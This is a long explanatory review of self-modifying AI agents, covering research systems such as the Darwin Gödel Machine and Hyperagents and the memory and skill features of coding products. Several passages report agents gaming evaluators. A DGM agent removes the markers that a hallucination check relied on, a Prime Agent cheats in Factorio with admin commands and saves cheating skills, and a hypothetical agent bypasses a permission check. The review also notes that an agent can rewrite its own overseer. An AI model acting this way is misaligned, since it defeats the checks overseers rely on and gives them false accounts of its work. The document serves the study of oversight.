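# Governance and infrastructure for AI systems that modify their own code or behaviour

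## What it means for an AI system to modify itself

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a task, carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running a test, returns the results, and repeats until the work is done. Most of this activity leaves the agent unchanged. Some agents also change parts of themselves that shape how they handle later tasks. They keep notes, store procedures for reuse, edit the program that runs them or, more rarely, produce the data on which their own model trains. Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own persistent parts and that affects its later behaviour.

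The idea is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite would be more useful than leaving the code alone. This rules out every improvement that the program cannot prove, which would probably be nearly all of them for software as messy as a language-model agent. Present systems therefore rely on tests, which provide much weaker evidence than proofs.

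### The parts of an agent and how they change

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent edits the program and runs the tests, but one test fails because the agent's account doesn't have permission to write to a protected folder. After a few attempts, the agent finds a command that bypasses the permission check, and the test passes. The agent then saves a skill, which is a written procedure that it will load whenever a later task looks similar. The skill contains the command and a line on when to use it. This hypothetical case elaborates one in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026).

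Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 108 methods in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*. They write the agent as A = (S, H, θ), where S is the stored assets, H is the harness (which they call the architecture) and θ is the model's parameters. The workaround could end up in any of the three. The last column of the table gives their count of the methods that mainly change each part.

| Part | What it holds | The workaround, if it ends up there | Methods |
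|---|---|---|---|
| Stored assets, S | Memories, skills, tools and instructions that the agent keeps between tasks | A skill file that the agent loads when a test fails | 51 |
| Harness, H | The program around the model: the order of steps, the checks, the division of work among several agents | A line of code that runs the command after every permission error | 43 |
| Model parameters, θ | The learned numbers that determine how the model responds | A tendency that the model picked up from training on transcripts in which the command worked | 14 |

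The rows run from shallow to deep. Anyone with access can open a skill file, read it and delete it. Even a tiny harness edit reaches every task that passes through the edited step. For example, moving a validation step ahead of a resource-intensive rewrite adds no new ability, but it changes which assumptions remain in the finished code. Once a lesson is in the parameters, it influences decisions without the agent looking anything up, and there is no file to delete. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a lesson at greater depth can affect more decisions and becomes harder to trace or reverse. This is only a tendency, since a skill that loads on every task may matter more than a branch of code that almost never runs. Zhou and colleagues' counts show where researchers are working, not which methods succeed.

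The meaning of "harness" is not settled. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) both divide an agent into only two parts, model and harness, and put memory and skills in the harness. The narrower sense, which excludes memory and skills, is better for questions of oversight because adding a note to a memory file and rewriting the code that enforces the agent's checks call for very different degrees of caution.

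The update rule is short. When agent A works on a task, it produces three things: a result z (here, the patch to the buggy program), a record τ of its actions and what came back, and feedback f, such as test results. An update mechanism U turns the record and the feedback into a candidate update, written with a tilde because it has not yet taken effect:

Ãₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ)

The next version of the agent, Aₜ₊₁, is Ãₜ₊₁ if the candidate passes the gate (the checks and approvals required before a candidate is used). Otherwise it is still Aₜ. In the example, U may just be a standing instruction to write down whatever worked, and the gate may just be the act of saving the file. The rule doesn't specify who accepts the candidate or on what evidence.

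The definition also doesn't specify when changes happen. The index t counts rounds of adaptation, not tasks, so an agent can change several times within one job. For example, Live-SWE-agent builds new tools for itself while repairing a single software issue. Adopting a change early makes use of fresh feedback but relies on limited evidence. Waiting allows wider testing, but the agent has to work without the change in the meantime.

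### Changing the agent and changing the program it works on

A coding agent's changes to itself are easy to confuse with its changes to the software it works on, because both the agent and its product consist of code. An agent can write a thousand patches to a company's program without modifying itself. It modifies itself when it keeps something from that work, such as a saved skill.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues set four conditions for what they call a self-evolving coding agent. The update must change an identifiable part of the agent. It must come from the agent's own coding experience. The agent must retain the update and use it in later work. And the update must make the agent measurably better than its previous version under comparable conditions. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, fails the first condition because only the draft changes.

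Requiring improvement makes sense in a survey of methods for making agents better, but oversight needs to catch changes that make an agent worse, so self-modification here requires only the other three conditions. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) instead requires that the agent itself decide when and what to change, without human approval at each step. That definition would exclude an agent whose owner approves every new skill, an arrangement an overseer would naturally want.

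Whether a change helped is a separate question, and the test that started the affair cannot settle it. The test checked the patch. It did not check the rule that the agent drew from the patch, which will apply to situations that the test never covered. Zhou and colleagues offer two measurements that keep the matter straight. One compares the old and new agent at the same decision point x:

δ(x) = d_TV(π_new(· | x), π_old(· | x))

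Here π gives the probability of each possible action, and d_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of actions. Zero means that the skill makes no difference at that point. A positive value means that behaviour has changed, for better or worse. The other measurement is the expected gain over a range of tasks D:

ΔJ = E[s(A_new, q; B) − s(A_old, q; B)], with tasks q drawn from D

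where s is a performance score and B is a budget of computation, equal for both versions so that a gain cannot come simply from extra attempts.

The workaround would probably have a large δ wherever a permission error occurs. Its ΔJ could well be positive too, if s counts only passed tests. Gong and colleagues argue more generally that selection may keep favouring unsafe updates if the evaluator rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations. Harmless additions can also fail to improve performance. CTIM-Rover, which added memories from earlier tasks to the repair agent AutoCodeRover, did no better than AutoCodeRover alone, and its developers suspected that irrelevant memories distracted the agent.

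AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, lies on the boundary between a system changing a program and a system changing itself. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the user supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program one or more scores. AlphaEvolve puts earlier versions from a database into a prompt and asks Gemini models for edits. It applies the edits, scores the result and stores promising versions for later rounds. This process changes the program but not the evaluation function or the search procedure, so Zhou, Hu and colleagues class the system as task solving. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes the same distinction.

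However, AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of its own instructions, so a small part of what steers the system can change during a run. The model proposes wording for the prompts, and the system stores these proposals in a separate database and evolves them alongside the programs. Results got worse when the team switched this feature off in a matrix-multiplication task.

The other complication is that some of AlphaEvolve's results feed back into Gemini, the model it runs on. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. The new rule made that operation 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and it cut overall training time by 1%. Google put it into production. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, describes the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing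 its next generation of AI chips.

Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and put the feedback loop at "on the order of months", which seems the right reading. A 1% saving makes the next model cheaper to train, but does not in itself make that model any better at finding the next saving. The loop closes only because people at Google deploy the result, train a new Gemini and build it into AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve barely modifies itself on its own, but it is one of the tools in a larger development process that does modify itself.

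### How long, how much, and with whom

Gong and colleagues describe self-improving systems along three dimensions. Persistence is how long the effect of a change lasts, from a single task to later versions of the system. Mutable scope is what may change: only the output, or also stored assets, parameters, the evaluator, or the update procedure itself. Loop closure is how much of the improvement cycle runs without outside involvement. The cycle consists of setting tasks, gathering feedback, proposing changes, choosing among them, and putting them into effect.

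Chen and colleagues describe three levels of loop closure. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite evaluates the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its changes with no human review.

A system can be high on one dimension and low on another, and the dimensions do not rank systems by intelligence. A simple note-keeping assistant may update a single text file in a fully closed loop, with no person involved. AlphaEvolve contributes to the training of a frontier model, which is far more consequential, but people handle each handoff between steps.

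Applied to the failing test, they separate three things that the word "self-improvement" tends to run together:

- Improvement within one task. The agent tries several commands, finds the one that works and finishes the job. When the session ends, the discovery is gone. A reviewer may still object to what the agent did, but the next task starts from the same agent.
- Lasting adaptation. The agent saves the workaround as a skill, and from then on it is a slightly different agent.
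- Revision of the improvement process. The agent edits the rule that decides which skills to save, so that any procedure followed by a passing test now enters the library automatically. The workaround was one bad skill, and the new rule will admit others like it.

Only this last case is strictly recursive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines the test as whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. This test applies regardless of which part of A has changed. For example, an agent can keep a skill for writing skills in the same folder as its other skills, but that skill shapes every later addition. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) points out in its definition of "recursive self-design" that recursion does not require a model to rewrite its own parameters.

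Many authors use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that, for software agents, it now also covers loops that improve an external artefact, such as prompts or tools, while the model never changes. The phrase in a paper's title is therefore poor evidence of what the system does. The sense that matters for oversight is AI improving the process that produces later AI. This is fully autonomous only when no human directs or approves the steps.

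Very little published work comes near that. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, which means improvement against a fixed, external evaluator with a human on the loop. Closed loops that also rewrite their own evaluators are rare. The papers are a sample, and the sorting relied on keyword rules with corrections by a single annotator. The finding is good evidence about the research literature, but it is weak evidence about the most advanced laboratories because work inside AI companies appears only where the companies choose to publish it.

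### Three settings for oversight

Self-modification takes place in three settings, and the saved workaround would pose a different problem in each.

The most familiar self-modifying systems are products that edit their own stored assets, such as coding assistants and personal agents that carry memories and skills from one session to the next. Their changes have high persistence and usually narrow scope. According to Zhou and colleagues, practical products favour assets people can inspect and harnesses people can edit. The agent's owner could therefore find the workaround by reading the skill folder, but may not read it.

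Research systems that rewrite their own code have a wider scope. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edits the program of a coding agent and keeps the tested versions as parents for further versions. This search normally runs offline, before anyone uses the result, so researchers have time to inspect it. But if the workaround raised an agent's score, the agent's descendants could inherit it, and a researcher who found it in one of them would have to work out which others carried it.

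When a company uses its models to help build their successors, no single system needs to modify itself. A model contributes code, training data or judgements to a process that produces a different model. Chen and colleagues describe a spectrum that the AI company Anthropic has drawn for this setting, from people writing all the code to agents designing and training the next model. According to Anthropic, current systems are still held back by the choice of research direction. The scope of modification here includes everything, even the parameters and the evaluators. If the company trains its next model on records of the coding agent at work, that model may inherit the shortcut, as Gong and colleagues warn, and deleting the skill file would then not remove the copy in the parameters.

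## Research systems that rewrite their own code

The best-known system that rewrites its own harness is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a joint project of the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with an experiment in which the agent edits its own code and a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) measures how well the edited version performs. "Darwin" refers to the search, which keeps a growing population of agents and can branch from any of them.

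### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search starts from one deliberately simple agent. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and has two tools: one runs shell commands, and the other views files and overwrites them whole. Each of the 80 rounds then goes as follows:

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent produced so far.
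2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a problem that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request as an ordinary programming job, except that the program it edits is its own. The edited copy is a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the main benchmark, the strongest children go on to a further 140.
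5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

This is a very low gate. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children passed it, and the rest were too broken to continue. The real filtering happens when the program chooses the next parent. Each agent i gets a weight:

wᵢ = sᵢ · hᵢ, where sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) and hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the share of problems the agent solves and nᵢ is the number of working children it has. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If neither has children, an agent that solves half the problems has a weight of 0.5 and one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the search is about equally likely to select either. This is useful because weak agents sometimes lead to strong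 ones. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two that scored lower than their parents.

The DGM's edits were fairly mundane. It added ways to view part of a file and to replace one piece of text without rewriting everything around it. It also added a check that made it try again if a patch was empty or changed only test files. Later versions generated several patches and used another model call to pick the best.

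All of these are changes to the harness. The model's parameters stay fixed, as do the benchmark, the archive's rules and the selection formula. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agent change the selection process because searching over that too could take far more computation. The prompt that asks o1 for a proposal is also fixed, so people wrote the instructions for deciding what kind of improvement to look for, but no one approves individual edits.

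### What the search achieved

SWE-bench problems are bug reports and feature requests from real open-source Python projects, and a patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues used part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by humans. Their best agent solved 50.0% of the problems they used, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. Their other benchmark, Polyglot, has shorter exercises in several programming languages. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

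The researchers also ran the search with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from the 50 problems used during the search, so they differ from the full-set results.

| Version | Who edits, and from which agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | No edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | Each parent edits itself; any archived agent can be a parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
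| Greedy | The best agent so far always edits itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | The starting agent makes every edit, to any archived agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent always edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the most difference. Without it, a bad edit became the basis for all later edits, and the search made almost no progress. Self-improvement accounts for only part of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench. The system gained 19 points even with an editor that never improved, so only the other 11 are evidence that better coding agents are also better at improving themselves.

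Those 11 points also came at a higher cost. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without self-improvement. The better agents also cost more to run on each problem than the starting agent. Some of the discoveries, such as writing several patches and choosing one, raise the score partly by using more computation.

The best evidence of real improvement is that the gains carried over to problems and a model that were not used while the agent evolved. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of their SWE-bench problems, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model.

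### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can affect, with limited network access and a strict time limit on each run. They monitored scores and code changes, and the archive recorded each agent's ancestry. They found no sign of harmful behaviour in the resulting agents, but in a side experiment an agent clearly gamed its evaluator.

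The experiment was about a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input got very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, although no tool had run. In one case it invented a report that all the tests had passed. Sakana AI's post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the false report stays in the agent's context, so the agent goes on as if its code had passed.

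The team asked the DGM to fix the fault. To measure progress, the team had the harness write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function looked for these markers in the model's text, where any marker had to be fake. Agents scored up to 2 points, averaged over three SWE-bench problems. The search ran for 150 rounds.

One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, partly through edits that removed invented tool results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its ancestry. It had stopped writing the markers that the checking function detects, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone, so the model could go on inventing results undetected.

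The team had hidden the checking function from the agents while the agents modified themselves, and reported that this kind of gaming was more common when the function was visible. But the check depended on markers produced by the agent's own code, which the agent could edit. An evaluator is not secure if the agent can alter any part of it. The record of code changes let the researchers see what had happened, but only after the agent had earned the top score, and a gate based only on scores would have accepted it.

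### What other systems may change, and who selects

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe a similar system with a simpler search. The best agent so far always makes the next edit, as in the greedy version of the DGM. "Best" means the highest value of a fixed formula:

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Robeyns and colleagues rate each agent by a value that is halved if the agent runs out of time. An agent can rate higher by becoming faster or cheaper, even if it solves no more problems. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. A separate run found little improvement on question sets in mathematics and science, where the underlying model already did well. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some additions meant to help the model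 reason interrupted its reasoning instead.

This system also has an overseer, a language model that checks on the running agent every 30 seconds by default and can send it a message or cancel its work. This is a sensible precaution, but the overseer is part of the code that the agent can rewrite, so a later version of the agent could have a weaker overseer.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps a branching population but chooses parents differently. An agent's own score can be a poor guide to its descendants' performance, as the two dips in the DGM's best line suggest. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It then uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible success rate for each clade, based on the results so far, and expands the clade with the highest draw.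 Clades with few results have a wide range of plausible rates, so they are still sometimes chosen. The machine's developers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing a clade's true long-run value would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's original machine. A real search can only estimate this value, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any actual edit is an improvement.

Live-SWE-agent builds its tools during a repair and has no separate search phase. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it mainly changes the tools in its harness. The same agent writes a tool and decides to use it, with no benchmark run in between.

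Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the DGM in *Hyperagents* to build the system that can change the most. They point out that the DGM relies on a coincidence, because solving its test problems and editing itself are both programming. An agent that gets better at one probably gets better at the other, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry would not thereby get better at editing code. A hyperagent therefore combines a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents, in one editable program. Its initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

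On Polyglot, the hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set. They were also tested outside programming, including on a task where the agent predicted whether conferences had accepted a research paper. Median accuracy on held-out papers rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for a hand-built reviewer. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. The unmodified DGM also scored zero, while a version adapted by hand scored 59%. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted version was not statistically significant, but they needed no adaptation by hand.

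Some of the edits improved the improvement process itself. The hyperagents wrote code to track scores across generations and began keeping notes on which changes had helped and which had gone too far. This is recursive in the strict sense, because the notes shape later edits. The agent still does not control the evaluator, the task data, the model or the number of rounds, and it controls the choice of parents only in a preliminary experiment.

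| System | What the agent may change | Who selects |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code: prompts, tools and workflow | A fixed formula that weighs score against number of children |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its own code, including its overseer | A fixed formula that takes the best agent so far |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own code | A sampling rule based on the results of all descendants |
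| Live-SWE-agent | Its harness, mainly tools, during a task | The agent itself, as it works |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the part that proposes changes | A fixed formula close to the DGM's |

### Why the scores do not show open-ended self-improvement

An open-ended self-improving system would keep finding new improvements with no built-in limit. The DGM's rise from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds fits that description, but it also fits a search that quickly finds the easy gains and then stalls. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether a longer DGM run would keep improving.

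The starting points were low, which left plenty of easy gains. OpenHands, a human-designed harness, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench problems with the same Claude model. The DGM's initial agent solved far fewer, and the DGM raised it to roughly the level of OpenHands. That is impressive for an automatic process, but the system caught up with known engineering without going beyond it. Robeyns and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their five-minute limit probably held down the early scores and that much of the initial gain came from faster editing.

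The problem sets were also small and narrow. With 50 problems, a score near 50% can vary by about 14 percentage points either way by chance. The gain from 17% to 53% is too big to be luck, but the ranking of agents is unreliable. In three consecutive rounds, the Self-Improving Coding Agent scored 44%, 27% and 53%. The DGM's larger set of 200 problems has a margin of about 7 points, but it covers only three Python projects, and about three quarters of the problems come from one, the web framework Django. This narrowness carries over into later work. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reuses the DGM's 50-problem set, half Django and half the documentation tool Sphinx, although it adds problems from a different benchmark.

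Both 2025 systems reported SWE-bench scores on problems that had also guided the search. When a program tests dozens of agents and picks the highest scorer, that agent has usually been a bit lucky, so its score overstates its ability. Zhou and colleagues warn that reusing problems can make adaptation to an evaluator look like general progress. The DGM's Polyglot results give an idea of the size of the effect. Its gain was 24 points on the 50 problems used in the search, but 16.5 on the full benchmark, which still includes those 50. Hyperagents avoid this weakness by keeping separate test problems for the final score, a practice that matters for any gate.

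The DGM's SWE-bench run had another leak, because o1's prompt for diagnosing a failure included the hidden tests for that problem. Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers in the logs and edits, and the gains on Polyglot also count against hard-coding as the explanation. Still, the step that decided what to change had access to information from the tests.

The benchmark is now considered less reliable. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). These flaws make a score of 50% hard to interpret as a level of ability, but they probably don't account for the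 DGM's gain, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests.

The fixed model probably sets the tightest limit. A better harness can help a model use its abilities, but there may be little left to gain once the model uses them well. For example, the agent that the DGM evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini lost most of its advantage over the starting agent when it was run with other models. It scored 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The SWE-bench agent kept its advantage when the model changed, so the limit depends on the task, but neither search could improve the model itself.

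The hyperagents provide the most direct test of whether improvement builds on itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took agents evolved on paper review and robot training and had them grade solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, a task new to them. They held the meta agent fixed and measured how much the best of up to 50 new task agents improved on the starting one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gain was zero with the original meta agent and 0.63 with the evolved ones. Transferring only the meta agent, the part that makes edits, gave 0.62, so it accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The agents had learned something general about improving agents, though part of the gain again came from getting answers into the required format.

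But experience helped the agents early on more than it raised the level they eventually reached. When both groups could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced agents reached 0.64 and the beginners 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

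## Self-modifying agents in commercial and open-source products

Most products that modify themselves do so by keeping notes, which is much simpler than rewriting their own code. A coding assistant, for example, records how to build a project or which style its user prefers, and loads these notes in later sessions. Some products also save procedures as skills, but few change their harness.

### Which products can change, and which part

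In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou and colleagues list 14 products as documented in September 2026. The table sorts them by the deepest part of each product that changes.

| Deepest part that changes | Products | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stored assets, mainly facts and preferences | Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Augment, OpenClaw | 6 |
| Stored assets, including procedures | Gemini CLI, Devin, Letta Code, Hermes Agent, Replit Agent | 5 |
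| Harness | Prime Agent, DeepSeek Harness, OpenBlock Agent | 3 |
| Model parameters | None | 0 |

To qualify for the survey's list, a product needs a documented way of keeping agent state for later steps, sessions or tasks. It doesn't have to run without people or be shown to work. The survey's definition of a self-evolving agent is stricter because it requires measurable improvement. The list is therefore evidence that these products can carry changes forward, but not that any of them improves as a result.

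The list is also limited to a representative selection of coding products. It relies on what companies publish, so it omits undocumented features and can include features that don't exist yet. OpenBlock Agent's entry, for instance, includes announced capabilities such as building skills and test suites, which is still only planned.

DeepSeek Harness is a borderline case for a different reason. Almost everything in it is a plugin, including the tools, the execution loop and the user interface, and a configuration file determines which plugins run together. In "Creator mode", developers or agents can inspect the running system, try out temporary plugins, and save a combination as a preset for later sessions. This is self-modification if an agent does it on the basis of its own work, but ordinary software configuration if a developer does it. So of the three products in which changes can extend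 to the harness, perhaps only Prime Agent clearly makes such changes by itself today.

Research methods tend to modify agents more deeply than products do. More than half of the methods that Zhou and colleagues surveyed mainly change the harness or the parameters, compared with three of the 14 products. Nearly all the research methods learn from execution outcomes such as test results, and only five use human judgements such as review comments or corrections, whereas several products save what their users tell them. Results from systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine are therefore a poor guide to what a commercial assistant will learn from its user.

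### How individual products handle a change

**Gemini CLI.** Google's command-line coding agent has an Auto Memory feature that drafts memory updates and skills from transcripts of past sessions and holds them for approval. When a user starts the program, a background agent looks for sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least 10 user messages. It reads the promising ones and drafts changes only if the evidence is strong, so many runs produce no drafts.

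The drafts go into an inbox, where the user can read, accept or discard each one. According to Google's *Auto Memory*, the background agent cannot edit active memory files, settings or credentials. An accepted memory update takes effect in the current session, and an accepted skill becomes available in the next session.

This approval step covers only the lessons that the background agent infers. If a user asks Gemini CLI to remember something, it can edit a memory file directly. Auto Memory is experimental and, according to the August 2026 documentation, off by default.

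**Claude Code.** Anthropic's coding agent saves notes without asking and leaves the user to check them. As it works, it records build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences in a folder for each project. It saves only what the model judges would be useful later, so some sessions add nothing. An index file in the folder links to more detailed notes. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is shorter, load at the start of every conversation, and the agent opens the other notes when it needs them.

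The memory feature was on by default in June 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes no approval step, but the interface displays a message when the agent writes a memory. Memories are plain text files on the user's machine, so the user can edit or delete them at any time. The user can also switch the feature off.

Anthropic also separates Claude Code's notes from its permission settings. The model treats notes as context that it may or may not follow, while the program enforces the settings whatever the model decides. If Claude Code had saved the workaround from the failing test as a note, the model might have tried the command again, but a setting that denies that command would still have blocked it. A bad note can do less damage when the agent can't edit its own permissions.

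**GitHub Copilot.** Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, also saves memories without approval, but it checks facts about the code before using them. When an agent discovers a fact likely to matter for future tasks, it calls a tool that stores it with citations to the lines of code that support it. A later agent looks up those lines in the version of the code it is working on, and uses the fact only if the code still supports it. GitHub (2026) reports that this check takes a few simple read operations and caused no significant delay in its tests.

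Checking facts when Copilot uses them is a good way to catch outdated ones. A fact may be true in one branch of a project and false in another, so checking it only when Copilot saves it would not be enough. Checking at the time of use also lets Copilot learn from proposed changes that a team closed without accepting, since a fact that depends on rejected code should fail the check.

However, the check establishes only that a fact is accurate, not that acting on it is a good idea. A memory that a certain script gets past the permission error could pass as long as the script is still there. Personal preferences get a weaker check. There may be no code to compare them with, so Copilot uses its "best judgment" to confirm that they still apply.

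Copilot's memories can also spread further than Claude Code's. A fact learned in one developer's session is available to everyone who uses Copilot Memory in that repository (the shared store of a project's code). Copilot's products also share these facts, so one found by the coding agent can influence Copilot's reviews of other people's code. To limit this spread, GitHub creates these facts only in response to actions by people with write access to the repository, and uses them only in that repository. Preferences apply only to the individual user.

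The owner of a repository can review and delete the facts Copilot has stored about it. Copilot also deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. Since May 2026, an administrator has been able to turn the feature off for a whole repository. As GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) explains, this stops Copilot from storing or reading facts there but doesn't delete existing ones. Asking Copilot to forget something doesn't necessarily delete it either. Copilot tells the user where to delete the memory and, if voting is available, votes it down.

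**Prime Agent** is an open-source coding agent that the company Prime Intellect released in August 2026. It can edit four parts of itself: notes added to its prompt, its memories, its skills, and the specifications of its sub-agents, which are copies of the agent that take on part of a job. Prime Intellect calls all four parts together the harness. In the narrower sense of that word, only the sub-agent specifications clearly belong to the harness, because they affect how the system divides its work.

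A procedure called "refine" makes the edits. A model reads the record of what the agent tried and what happened, and proposes the smallest edit that would help. The planning runs in the background, and the program applies the edit before the agent's next turn. The agent can start this procedure itself when it notices a repeated failure or a useful tactic. Each edit is stored with its trigger and outcome, and anyone who finds a bad one can reverse it by its ID. The procedure is not allowed to edit the base system prompt, which contains the agent's instructions.

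Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* does not describe any step where a user approves the agent's edits to itself. For unattended work, the agent has a "gate" setting that runs a command, such as a test suite, before the agent may finish. This command checks the agent's work but not its self-edits.

Prime Intellect tested the agent on Factorio, a video game about building automated factories. At first, the agent saved useful skills and designed increasingly efficient layouts. Then it found it could use administrator commands to place resources directly into its machines. It did so despite recurring reminders not to cheat, and the refine procedure began producing skills for cheating efficiently. Being able to reverse an edit helps only if somebody notices that the edit is bad. Cheating raised the production score, the main measure of success, so the score did not reveal the problem.

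**Hermes Agent**, an open-source agent from Nous Research, saves skills as it works. The site gmagazine reports that it may do so after a task with five or more tool calls, or after getting stuck and then finding a solution. It also reports that approval is off by default, so the agent saves skills without review, and that turning approval on sends every new skill to a folder for review. Gmagazine is a secondary source, but its account is consistent with Nous Research's *Skills System*, which states that the approval gate applies only if the user has it on.

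Hermes also has a curator, a program that maintains the skill library. By default, it marks unused skills as stale and eventually archives them. It can also merge overlapping skills, but Nous Research leaves this off by default because each run costs money and makes broad changes to the library. A user can "pin" a skill so that neither the curator nor the agent can change it.

This protection matters because an automatic clean-up could archive a skill that a person wrote and rarely needed. In May 2026, Nous Research warned that the curator could not distinguish skills written by hand from those the agent had saved, and advised users to preview its proposals before its first real run.

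OpenClaw is a community project, not a company's product. Zhou and colleagues group it with the products that keep facts, preferences and workspace context between sessions. They don't report who approves its changes, so the comparison below omits it.

| Product | What changes | Who approves | Default setting | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Memories and skills inferred from past sessions | The user | Off | Discard the draft, or edit the file after accepting it |
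| Claude Code | Notes on the project and the user's preferences | Nobody in advance | On | Edit or delete the notes |
| GitHub Copilot | Facts about a repository, personal preferences | Nobody in advance; Copilot checks facts before use | On for individual plans; an administrator must enable it for organisations | Delete the memory; unused ones expire after 28 days |
| Prime Agent | Prompt notes, memories, skills, sub-agent specifications | No approval step described | Built in; the agent can start an edit itself | Reverse the edit by its ID |
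| Hermes Agent | Skills | Nobody, unless the user turns on approval | Saves skills without approval | Edit or delete the skill |

Only one product in the table requires approval for the changes its agent infers, and it is also the only one with the whole feature off by default. Someone who pays for an individual Copilot plan or installs Claude Code, and never opens the settings, has an agent that can change its later behaviour without anyone's approval. Five products are too few to establish a general rule, but there is an obvious reason for the pattern. Automatic memory appeals to users because it saves them effort, and they would lose some of that saving if they had to review every note.

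Copilot gives organisations more protection than individuals, because an administrator must first enable its memory feature. However, the administrator does not approve each memory.

### How many agents modify themselves

Three different counts are easy to confuse: firms that use agents, products that can modify themselves, and agents that actually do so.

Surveys of business adoption measure how widely firms use agents. They don't measure self-modification, because a firm could run thousands of agents that start every task from the same state.

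The list of 14 products belongs to the second count. It would be larger if it included agents for other kinds of work. Each product counts equally, regardless of how many users it has.

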